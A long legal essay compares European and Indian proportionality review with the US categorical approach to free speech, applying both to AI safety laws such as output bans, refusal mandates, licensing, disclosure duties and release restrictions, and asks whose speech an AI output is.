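# Proportionality Review and US Free Speech Doctrine as Tests for AI Safety Law

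## AI safety rules that touch speech, and the two legal traditions

Proportionality review and the categorical approach are the two main methods courts use to decide whether a law restricts free expression too much. Courts in Europe, India and many other places use proportionality review, which asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, helps achieve it, is the least restrictive effective means, and is justified given how much it limits the right. US courts use the categorical approach, in which the type of speech and the type of law largely determine how strictly a court reviews the law. Judges developed both methods in cases about newspapers, films, broadcasts and street protests. Legislators are now writing AI safety rules, many of which control what an AI system produces, what its developer must publish, or whether the public gets access to the system. Such a rule can lead to a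 free speech case even if its purpose has nothing to do with censorship.

### Five kinds of rule

An output control forbids an AI system to produce certain material. A recent example is the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect on December 2, 2026, under the AI Act, the Union's main AI statute. The ban prohibits AI-generated non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The provision on intimate content, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), applies to realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Few people would defend the material, but the ban still raises a free speech question because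 it singles out pictures and sound by what they depict. US lawyers call a law content-based when it applies to speech because of its subject or message, and US judges start out suspicious of such laws.

A refusal mandate is a legal duty to make a model decline certain requests. The EU's nudification ban comes close to containing one. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not place a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against creating the material it bans, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. For weapons, US Representative Greg Casar complained to Common Dreams that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block" help with mass destruction. A mandate would make that blocking compulsory. This is difficult for free speech because the model refuses before it writes an answer, so nobody can examine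 the answer and decide whether it was harmful. A developer who fears a fine will probably set the model to refuse too often, which would also deny answers to people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as toxicologists and crime novelists.

Licensing requires a developer to satisfy the government before deploying a system. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something similar in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with the bill's duties for developers. The text on Congress.wiki sets the fine at no less than $1 million per day. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill covers systems trained with more than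 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is meant to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Nextgov describes the fine both as a penalty for deploying without having taken part in the programme and as a penalty for operating without government clearance. These are legally different, because a developer can meet a testing duty by undergoing the tests, while an official decides whether to grant clearance. The bill's wording looks closer to a testing duty. A true clearance requirement would raise the problem of prior restraint, a government order or licence requirement that blocks expression before it happens, which is how governments once controlled printing presses.

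Disclosure duties require a company to publish or hand over information. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already impose disclosure duties at state level. The AI Act more narrowly requires providers of generative systems to mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. All of these duties involve compelled speech, meaning speech required by law. A machine-readable tag states a plain fact about a file, while a company's statement on whether its own product could cause a catastrophe is closer to a disputed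 opinion.

Restrictions on releasing a model let the government stop a release or reverse it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws. In July, two House members had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models. That bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The free speech question arises most directly when a developer wants to publish the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves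 and that others can copy and run. A court could see this as publishing a document or as shipping a machine, and the legal result may depend on which description it accepts.

### The constitutional texts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". It has no limitation clause setting out which aims can justify a restriction or how to test one. The ban is not absolute, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Freedom of Speech and Press*. Governments may prohibit some types of speech outright and constrain others more easily, and judges worked out these exceptions case by case. Judges also applied the Amendment to the states, through the Fourteenth Amendment, beginning with *Gitlow v. New York* in 1925, according to a Cleveland State University course outline (2024). Under the state action doctrine,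 the First Amendment still binds only governments, so a private AI company cannot violate it by making its own chatbot refuse a question.

The second paragraph of Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights is an express limitation clause. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 10 gives the full text. A restriction must be "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society", and it must serve one of the aims on a closed list. The list includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health, so a law against AI-assisted attacks should easily meet the last requirement. The first paragraph also lets states license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". The text dates from 1950 and does not mention AI models, so a European government that wanted to license them would presumably have to justify the licence under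 the second paragraph, like any other restriction.

The EU has its own catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It has ranked as primary EU law since December 1, 2009, as a vice-president of the EU's Court of Justice noted in *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights*. Article 11 of the Charter protects expression without stating any limits. The limits are in Article 52(1), which applies to every Charter right. A limitation must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and genuinely serve an objective of general interest or the rights of others, all "subject to the principle of proportionality". Among the American, European and Indian provisions, only Article 52(1) uses the word "proportionality". Judges in Strasbourg and New Delhi derived the principle from the words "necessary" and "reasonable", respectively.

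Article 52(3) of the Charter narrows the gap between the seemingly wider term "general interest" and the Convention's closed list of aims. It gives Charter rights the same meaning and scope as the Convention rights they correspond to. The official explanations, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reprints in *Article 52*, match Article 11 of the Charter with Article 10 of the Convention. EU lawmakers therefore have to respect the Convention's limits as well, and the Charter may protect speech more than the Convention does but not less.

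India's constitution protects free speech in Article 19(1)(a) and sets out the permitted limits in Article 19(2). The right belongs to "all citizens", so a foreign AI company is poorly placed to claim it, though its Indian users can. Article 19(2), which appears in full in Indian Kanoon's *Article 19(2) in Constitution of India*, allows "reasonable restrictions" to protect India's sovereignty and integrity, its security, its good relations with other countries, public order, and decency or morality. It also allows restrictions on defamation, contempt of court and incitement to an offence. The list does not include public safety or health. The first question in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023) was whether the list is closed. The court held that it is, in a lead judgment by V. Ramasubramanian, as India's Attorney General and the senior lawyer assisting the court had both argued.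 A government defending an AI safety law in India would therefore have to bring catastrophic risk under a listed ground, such as public order or the security of the State.

### Who reviews what

In the United States, any court can find a statute unconstitutional in an ordinary lawsuit. A company that objects to a state AI law usually sues in a federal district court and asks the judge to suspend the law while the case runs. The loser can appeal to a regional circuit court. The Supreme Court then chooses which disputes to take, often those on which two circuits have disagreed.

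In Europe, several courts share the task of reviewing laws. The Court of Justice of the EU, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law and is the only court that can declare an EU statute such as the AI Act invalid. A developer who wanted to contest a fine under the nudification ban would start in a national court. If that court seriously doubted whether the ban complies with the Charter, it would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

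The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. It hears complaints against states, normally after the complainant has exhausted the national courts. It can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot strike down a law. Nobody can bring a complaint there against the EU, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention's preamble now includes a principle of subsidiarity, under which states and the Court share responsibility for protecting rights. The Court leaves national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation. National constitutional courts, such as Germany's, test national statutes against the national constitution.

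The route is shorter in India because Article 32 of its constitution lets a person petition the Supreme Court directly over a fundamental right. The High Courts of the states also hear such cases. *Kaushal Kishor* combined a direct petition with an appeal from the High Court of Kerala.

### Coverage, protection and the reach of a challenge

Before applying any test, a court has to decide whether the case is about speech. In *The Coverage/Protection Distinction in the Law of Freedom of Speech*, Tushnet (2017) defines the First Amendment's coverage as the human activities whose regulation judges evaluate under the Amendment. Protection concerns when regulating those activities violates it. Perjury, fraud and price-fixing agreements consist of words, yet courts have long punished them without any First Amendment analysis. A newspaper article is covered, but a law against publishing it might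 still survive if the government's reasons were strong enough.

The line between covered and uncovered speech moves. In *Out of Range*, Frederick Schauer accepts the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier's point that First Amendment doctrines have applied for generations to obscenity, libel, commercial speech and "fighting words", the textbook examples of uncovered speech. Tushnet thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have put the whole distinction under pressure.

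*The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine*, in The Regulatory Review, describes how two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether content moderation is speech. Florida had required social media platforms to carry certain speakers, including journalists and political candidates, and Texas had barred platforms from moderating posts based on viewpoint. The Eleventh Circuit held that Florida's law was probably unconstitutional because a platform's decisions about what to host are protected expressive choices. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law on the ground that content moderation is "not speech" at all. If a court took the Fifth Circuit's view of a developer's choices about what its model will answer, the developer could not base a free speech challenge to a refusal mandate on those choices, however badly the mandate was drafted.

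Coverage, the question of whether free speech protection applies at all, decides fewer cases in Europe than in the United States. The Strasbourg court applies Article 10 of the Convention even to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Article 17 lets it turn away people who abuse the right, but most of the argument is about whether a restriction is justified. The Council of Europe's *New Guidance Note on Generative AI Implications for Freedom of Expression* (2025) already examines the technology's effects on the Article 10 right, though it does not bind courts. It is still quite possible for the same AI safety rule to get full review in Europe and none in the United States, although the First Amendment's reputation would suggest the opposite.

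A challenger can also choose how much of a law to attack. In a facial challenge, the challenger asks the court to invalidate the whole law. In an as-applied challenge, the court decides only whether the government may enforce the law against this person in these circumstances, and the law still binds everyone else. Companies prefer facial challenges because they can bring one before paying any fine and a win removes the law for good, but these challenges are harder to win. In a free speech case, the US Supreme Court asks whether the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, so a judge must examine what the law covers. The lower courts had not done this for the Florida and Texas laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), so the Supreme Court sent both cases back for them to do it.

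AI statutes are awkward for facial challenges because the systems they cover have so many uses. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would apply to a large model whether people used it for political essays, software or protein design, and the free speech argument is much stronger for the essays than for protein design. In Europe, whether judges review a law itself or its application to one person depends mostly on the court. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg normally rules on what a state did to a particular applicant, while France's Constitutional Council can strike a provision from a statute before the statute takes effect.

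### Why the traditions diverged

Part of the explanation is textual. Judges with a limitation clause can ask whether the government has met its conditions, but US judges had no such clause to apply. They could still have invented a proportionality test, just as they invented their exceptions, but they mostly chose categories. The usual explanation for that choice is distrust of government. If officials tend to abuse power over speech, it makes sense to fix the rules in advance and leave little for judges to weigh during a crisis. A related American idea is the "marketplace of ideas", which holds that competition among speakers corrects errors better than the state could.

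European lawyers also see the state as a possible censor, but they see it as a guarantor of speech as well. The Strasbourg court reads the exceptions strictly and requires convincing proof that a restriction is necessary. States also have positive obligations to make Convention rights effective, sometimes by regulating private companies, and many European courts apply constitutional rights to disputes between private parties, which is known as horizontal effect. *Democratic Freedom of Expression and Disinformation* (2025) argues that US law often rejects both restrictions on speech and structural measures to support public debate, while European law accepts both, at least in part. The chapter favours the European side but concedes that European ideas of free expression are "somewhat inconsistent".

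The two attitudes came into conflict in December 2025, when the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the decision "censoring Americans". The EU replied that the Act had "nothing to do with censorship". The Regulatory Review notes that the fine was for breaches of transparency duties, including a failure to give researchers access to public data, and not for leaving any particular post online. AI disclosure laws will probably lead to the same dispute.

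India fits the explanation based on trust less well. In 1951, after the Supreme Court ruled against the government in two press cases, parliament rewrote Article 19(2) of the constitution to add three grounds for restricting speech: public order, friendly relations with foreign States and incitement to an offence. The same amendment inserted "reasonable" before "restrictions", and Indian judges have used that word ever since to review how the government applies the wider grounds.

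## How each court test works, step by step

The word "reasonable" lets Indian judges decide how much to demand of the government for each restriction. American judges decide most of this beforehand, when they classify the speech and the law.

### The American sequence

A US judge starts with coverage, which gives states an incentive to describe speech as conduct. Colorado did this when it defended its ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, which is treatment intended to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. It argued that its rule for licensed counsellors burdened speech only incidentally. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, SCOTUSblog reports, and found that the ban discriminated against a talk therapist because of her views. The Court reasoned that, despite her professional licence, "speech is all Colorado seeks to regulate,"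 according to the official summary, which FindLaw reprints.

The judge then checks whether the speech belongs to a category that the First Amendment has never protected. Justice Clarence Thomas named the main categories in the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025): obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. A law that restricts only such speech gets rational-basis review, which it passes if anyone can conceive of a rational reason for it. The categories are based on historical tradition, and the leading case on adding to them is *United States v. Stevens* (2010). Robert Stevens had sold videos of dogfights, and a federal statute made it a crime to sell depictions of animal cruelty. The government wanted judges to recognise new unprotected categories by weighing the value of the speech against its harm to society. Chief Justice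 John Roberts called that idea "startling and dangerous". After *Stevens*, a legislature cannot add "dangerous AI output" to the list merely because the output is dangerous. It would have to fit the output into an old category or find a tradition of banning it that courts have overlooked.

If the speech is protected, the judge decides whether the law is content-based. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed an Arizona town's sign code that put tighter limits on signs directing people to a church service than on political signs. The Court held that a law is content-based if its text singles out speech by its topic, idea or message, even if the government's motive is benign. A law with neutral wording is also content-based if the government can justify it only by referring to what the speech says.

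Content-based laws face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the interest. Thomas counted only one case in which the Supreme Court had held that a speech law triggered this test and passed it, a 2010 decision on support for foreign terrorist organisations. He excluded a 2015 ruling on fundraising by judicial candidates because only four of the five justices in the majority thought strict scrutiny applied. He thought the test works only if it is nearly always fatal. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in the same case, described it as "highly rigorous but not fatal".

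Content-neutral laws, and laws that burden speech only as a side effect, get intermediate scrutiny. Its classic form comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse. Under *O'Brien*, a rule that restricts expressive conduct has to meet four conditions:

1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
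2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is "no greater than is essential" to the interest.

In the Court's later wording of the last condition, a law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The law does not have to be the least restrictive means, even though the condition sounds as if it requires that. A milder alternative does not by itself make the law fail, provided the government would achieve less without the law.

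### How *Paxton* chose its tier

Texas's H.B. 1181, passed in 2023, requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Sites must use government identification or transaction records, or face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Adults have a right to see much of this material, even though it is obscene for children. Three courts reviewed the law and applied three different tiers of scrutiny. The district judge applied strict scrutiny and suspended the law. The Fifth Circuit applied rational-basis review and lifted the suspension. The Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny by six votes to three.

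Thomas reached that result by treating the age check as part of an older power. States may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and that power includes the ordinary means of using it, such as asking for proof of age. He reasoned that adults may see the material but have no right to see it without proving their age, so the burden on them is incidental, like the burden on the man who wanted to protest by burning a government document. Thomas also argued that strict scrutiny could not be the right test because it would put at risk the age checks that shops have carried out for decades.

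Kagan called this backwards, since a judge should first find the standard and then apply it to reach the result. She argued that the statute singles out speech by its content and burdens adults' access to it, which requires strict scrutiny under *Reed*. She also cited four earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws that limited adults' access to sexual material to protect children. Thomas answered that all four concerned outright bans. FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, wrote in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the decision "appeared outcome-driven."

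The choice of tier mattered most when the Court considered alternatives to the Texas law. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court kept a similar federal law blocked because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would protect children less well. The companies challenging the Texas law also proposed filtering. Thomas wrote that even if filters worked as well or better, intermediate scrutiny did not require Texas to choose them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) also notes that the Court used a less stringent test than in 2004.

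A state defending an AI law will want to borrow this reasoning, but it may apply only narrowly. Thomas conceded that a burden on fully protected speech triggers the same scrutiny as a ban. *Paxton* should help a state that wants age checks on sexually explicit chatbots, but it offers much less support for making adults identify themselves before asking about chemistry.

### The four stages of proportionality

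A court using proportionality review first checks that the restriction has a clear enough basis in law. It then asks four questions in order. The government must justify the restriction throughout, but how much it must prove varies by stage.

The government first names a legitimate aim for the law. This is easy, since it can claim that almost any statute protects public safety or the rights of others. Laws usually fail this step because their real purpose is hostility to an opinion or a group. In *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), for example, the Strasbourg court rejected the argument that bans on "promoting" homosexuality to minors advanced morals, health or the rights of others.

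The court next considers suitability, which means whether the measure helps to achieve the aim at all. A partial contribution is enough, and judges usually accept a reasonable prediction that the measure will help. Few measures fail this test, and those that do tend to be slightly absurd. In 1980 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that made falconers pass a shooting test, because falconers do not hunt with guns.

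The necessity test is harder to pass, because judges ask whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well. In practice, the challenger proposes one and the government has to explain why it would fall short. The laws that fail are usually blanket rules. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), Canada's Supreme Court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising at this stage because the government had not shown that a partial ban would be less effective. It also rejected mandatory health warnings that did not name their source, since nobody had proved that attributing them to the government would make them less effective. But the alternative must work equally well, so a less restrictive measure that achieves 80% of the benefit does not make the stricter law unnecessary.

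The court considers that missing 20% in the final stage, called proportionality in the strict sense, or balancing. It compares how much the law advances its aim with how much it restricts the right. The German theorist Robert Alexy has written this comparison as a formula. No rule of evidence can settle the comparison, so the government has to persuade the judges that the gain is worth the loss. A law can fail here even if it works and nobody has found a good substitute. Germany's *Lüth* judgment (1958) shows this reasoning in a speech case. A Hamburg official had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed antisemitic propaganda for the Nazis, and the civil courts ordered the official to stop. The Constitutional Court overturned the order because those courts had given too little weight to speech on a matter of public importance.

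German judges tend to let laws pass the earlier stages and decide cases at the final balancing stage. At the suitability and necessity stages, they give parliament some latitude in assessing uncertain facts. Canadian judges more often decide cases at the necessity stage, which lets them avoid saying openly that one value outweighs another.

The Strasbourg court rarely applies the stages one at a time. Since *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), it has read "necessary in a democratic society" as requiring a "pressing social need". It then asks whether the restriction was proportionate and whether the national authorities gave relevant and sufficient reasons, so suitability, necessity and balancing tend to merge. The margin of appreciation can considerably weaken the necessity test. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld a British ban on paid political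 advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The majority mainly asked whether Parliament had stayed within its margin, not whether it could have written a milder rule.

The Luxembourg court follows the order of Article 52(1) of the Charter. It first asks whether a measure respects the essence of the right, which no public benefit can outweigh, and then focuses mostly on necessity. *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022) concerned an EU copyright rule that in effect made large platforms filter uploads. Poland proposed a version without the filtering. The court agreed that this would restrict speech less but found that it would protect copyright less effectively, so Poland's necessity argument failed. The court upheld the rule because of the safeguards it contained, and added that a filter unable to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would violate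 freedom of expression. That warning is probably relevant to AI refusal systems too.

### A label on AI-generated text

Suppose a legislature orders everyone who publishes AI-generated text to add the line "written by AI", on pain of a modest fine.

In the United States, the label is speech, and no historical category of unprotected speech covers unlabeled text. It is less clear whether the law is content-based. The state would argue that the duty to label depends on how someone produced the text, not on its message. It could cite *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Court treated a rule about a sign's location as content-neutral even though an inspector had to read the sign to apply it. The publisher would cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court reasoned that California altered the content of pregnancy clinics' speech by requiring them to post particular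 notices. The publisher's argument looks stronger, and it leads to strict scrutiny.

*Chiles* left in place an exception for laws that require factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. A company selling a chatbot might fall under this exception, and would then probably have to print the label. The exception would not cover a volunteer who drafts campaign leaflets with the same chatbot, so the state would have to prove a compelling need for the label and explain why a narrower duty, covering only text that impersonates a real person, would not be enough. The state would probably lose. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, reads *Chiles* as a "direct warning" to states that want to mandate AI disclosures. That overstates what the case means for this label, because Colorado had favoured one view in a dispute, whereas "written by AI" is neutral on everything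 the text discusses.

A European court would accept preventing deception as a legitimate aim, and in Strasbourg that aim would probably fall under protecting the rights of others. The label would pass suitability even though dishonest publishers would leave it off. Necessity depends on how the duty is drafted. An invisible, machine-readable mark would intrude less, but it would not inform readers who never check for one. A duty that exempts text reviewed by a human editor would restrict less and might inform readers nearly as well. The EU's AI Act has such an exemption in its labelling rule for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. At the balancing stage, adding one short line is almost no burden for a chatbot company. The burden on the campaign volunteer is greater, because readers may dismiss a labelled leaflet, but a European court could still find it acceptable.

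Judges using either method would probably uphold the label for the company, but they could well disagree about the volunteer. The American judge would decide the volunteer's case mainly by finding that the leaflet is not commercial. The European judge would have to estimate how much a label harms a political leaflet, and there may be little evidence about that.

### How much the methods overlap

Courts that use proportionality also use categories. The German constitution allows "general laws", meaning laws not aimed at a particular opinion, to limit opinion. This resembles the American rule on content. In its *Wunsiedel* decision (2009), the Constitutional Court admitted that a criminal ban on glorifying Nazi rule was not a general law, and it upheld the ban only by recognising an exception based on German history. In 1994 the court had held that Holocaust denial, as a proven falsehood, fell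 outside the protection of opinion.

Proportionality has also had an advocate on the US Supreme Court, Justice Stephen Breyer, who used it in a long series of separate opinions before retiring in 2022. *Justice Breyer's Balanced Reasoning on Free Speech*, by Tsesis, traces how his method developed. By the time of *Reed*, Breyer was asking how seriously a law harmed speech, how important its objectives were, how far it would achieve them, and whether less restrictive means existed. These questions closely match the European stages, but he weighed them together instead of treating each as a separate test the law had to pass. He also accepted, as the final European stage does, that a law could be disproportionate even without a clearly better alternative.

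Breyer did not want to abolish categories. He supported strict review for matters such as political speech but resisted it for what he called ordinary economic regulation. In 2011, he dissented when the Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of pharmacy records for drug marketing, because he thought the effect on speech was indirect and entirely commercial. In *Reed* he agreed that the sign code was invalid but wanted to treat content discrimination as a "rule of thumb" rather than an "automatic strict scrutiny trigger", according to the Free Speech Center's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*. Kagan, who also wrote separately in *Reed*, would have reserved strict scrutiny for laws that raise a real danger of an illegitimate government purpose.

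Breyer's method supplied the deciding votes in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. Four justices applied something close to strict scrutiny and voted to strike down the federal law against such lies. Breyer and Kagan reached the same result through proportionality, reasoning that a narrower statute could protect the medal's honour. But Breyer's approach never became the Court's general test, and critics such as the law professors Vikram Amar and Alan Brownstein called it "free-form balancing". Tsesis defends the method but concedes that it gives judges no definite guidance on which considerations should weigh more.

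Valeska (2026) makes a stronger claim about overlap, arguing in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* that American appeals courts already practise proportionality review under another name. One of Valeska's examples is *McCraw v. City of Oklahoma City* (2020). The city had barred pedestrians from standing on many traffic medians, where people held signs and asked for money, and said the rule was for safety. The Tenth Circuit noted that the city could not point to any accident involving a pedestrian on a median. It faulted the city for not addressing narrower rules, such as limiting the ban to the most dangerous medians or to peak hours. It also rejected pavements as a substitute, because drivers could not see signs there as well.

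To see how common such results are, Valeska collected 434 federal appellate decisions from 2006 to 2025. Valeska searched the legal database Westlaw for First Amendment terms combined with "intermediate scrutiny" and common phrases about tailoring, then followed citations to find more cases. A decision qualified if the court named intermediate scrutiny or applied a test that worked the same way. Valeska left out cases that ended on a threshold question, such as a finding that an advertisement was misleading and therefore unprotected. Claimants won 173 cases, or 40%. In Ashutosh Bhagwat's earlier study, on which Valeska modelled the categories, claimants won about 27% of cases from 1983 to 2005.

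| Type of case | Decisions, 2006–2025 | Claimants won, 2006–2025 | Claimants won, 1983–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-neutral rules | 231 | 35% | 19% |
| Commercial speech | 85 | 55% | 39% |
| Public employees' speech | 59 | 46% | 50% |
| Zoning and similar rules for adult businesses | 42 | 24% | 35% |
| Political donations and compelled disclosure of associations | 17 | 47% | not given |
| All | 434 | 40% | 27% |

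Challengers' win rate nearly doubled within the largest category, so the rise is not simply the result of more cases in categories where they usually win. The largest category is also the most relevant to an AI law that a court has classified as content-neutral. For developers in California, the relevant court is the Ninth Circuit, where claimants won 39% of 79 cases.

But a win rate is a poor measure of how strict a test is. Valeska acknowledges that the data cannot separate a change in judges' method from changes in which cases people bring, how legislatures write statutes, or the political climate. The coding also favors challengers, since it counts a case as a win if they obtained any relief on any claim under intermediate scrutiny. The rate fell from 43% in the first decade to 36% in the second. Valeska suggests that governments may have responded to tougher review by writing better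 laws, but admits that the figures cannot prove it. That is plausible, but if tougher review can first raise the win rate and later lower it, the rate is weak evidence of whether review got tougher. The opinions are better evidence, and *McCraw* reads a lot like a European judgment on necessity.

*McCraw* lacks the final stage of proportionality. The Tenth Circuit did not say that the median ban was effective and necessary but restricted too much speech. Valeska's proposed reform would not require that step either. Judges would examine the government's interest, its proof, the burden on speech and the alternatives, and would uphold a law that survived the comparison with alternatives. American intermediate scrutiny at its most demanding therefore resembles the first three stages of proportionality. In its least demanding form, applied in *Paxton* and the TikTok case of the same year, judges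 do not seriously examine necessity. Valeska criticises both decisions for this and points out that no justice in either case wrote separately to ask for a stricter intermediate test. Kagan wanted strict scrutiny in *Paxton*, but she did not dispute the majority's view that intermediate scrutiny lets a state reject a less restrictive alternative.

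## Whether AI outputs are protected speech, and whose right is at stake

American intermediate scrutiny and European proportionality both assume that a law restricts somebody's speech, but it is hard to say whose speech a chatbot's paragraph is. The developer trained the model but never saw the paragraph, the user asked for it but did not write it, and the model has no legal rights. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that none of them has a full free speech claim, so American courts should review AI safety laws more leniently than laws on human speech. (Salib advises the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic AI risk.) Opponents reply that the reader has a right to read the paragraph, whoever wrote it.

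### The developer

The developer's best argument is that it exercises editorial control. American courts protect people who select and arrange other people's words, such as newspaper editors and parade organisers. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case about the Florida and Texas social media laws, five justices extended this protection to social media feeds, reasoning that a platform makes expressive choices when it decides which posts to show, how to rank them and which to remove. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom, applies the same reasoning to AI companies, which choose the training data, set the goals of training and decide what a model should refuse. Its example is Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google because they understood that it controlled the slant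 of the pictures, and Google soon changed that slant.

Salib answers that developers who speak through software start with a message and build the software to convey it. The video game *Papers, Please*, which casts the player as a border guard in a totalitarian state, conveys its designer's view of such states. The developer of a language model instead wants a system that can produce almost any message. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message to convey. Developers do train models to behave well, but Salib compares this to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the daughter says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said that she loves Jennifer, and she may not even like her.

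This works better for ordinary answers than for refusals. A company that trains its model not to write racist jokes has made a decision about a particular kind of message. Salib concedes that the training itself might be expressive, though he thinks it is closer to quality control in a factory. But he wrote before *Moody*, and a law forbidding such training would look a lot like the Texas law in that case. At a congressional panel in September 2026, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both extremes and said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive (NetCaucus, 2026, transcript).

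Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the *Moody* majority but wrote separately about automation. A platform's owners might decide to remove hateful posts and use software to find them, or let a language model decide what counts as hateful. Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether anyone with speech rights has made an "inherently expressive choice" when the model decides. Barthold thinks courts should not ask this, because they would have to measure how much human choice went into Jackson Pollock's splashes of paint, or into an editor's decision to run an article after flipping a coin.

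Lower courts have considered this question anyway, and Barthold lists rulings by the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court that relied on Barrett's opinion. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to suspend a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that the court protected a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. The case did not involve chatbots, but if courts applied the same distinction to them, a developer would have a stronger First Amendment claim to its model's refusals than to its answers. That would make it easier for states to require more refusals and harder to require fewer.

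### The user and the model

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats AI as the user's instrument, so that a ban on certain outputs regulates a person and not a machine. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) similarly argues that denying AI outputs protection would remove human agency from a new form of communication. The argument is strongest when someone uses a chatbot to fix the grammar in a letter, because nearly all the content is the user's own.

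Most requests are different, according to Salib. Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which is not in the traditional recipe. The mistake is Betty's because the poem is her speech. It becomes Amber's speech only if Amber adopts it, for example by reciting it in the street. In the same way, a user who posts a chatbot's slogan is speaking, but a safety law would stop the model from producing the slogan before the user could adopt it.

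The line between producing and adopting is less clear when someone writes with a model over many drafts, choosing and revising as they go. A law that blocks the next draft then affects what that person can publish. In such cases, Salib treats the model as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, which would lead to intermediate scrutiny. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson also discuss AI as a tool in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), but they think it deserves full protection, as the internet does.

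Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986) for the weaker standard. In that case, the Supreme Court treated a zoning rule for adult cinemas as content-neutral because the city wanted to prevent crime around the cinemas, not to suppress the films. A ban on weapons instructions would likewise aim to prevent deaths, not to suppress ideas. But *Renton* is weak support after *Reed*, the Arizona sign case, because the text of such a ban would single out a subject, whatever the state's motive. Courts have rarely applied *Renton* to anything except adult businesses, so a state would be asking a judge to extend an unusual exception.

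The model's own claim to speech rights is the weakest. The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that a sufficiently capable machine could contribute to public debate and the search for truth, two of the reasons for protecting speech. Salib points out that Belgians contribute to both, yet foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. Animals have none either. In 1983 the Eleventh Circuit declined to hear a claim that a city had violated the free speech of Blackie, a talking cat. The court also refused to let his owners assert his rights, on the ground that Blackie "can clearly speak for himself" (quoted in Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, *Intentionally Unintentional*, 2025).

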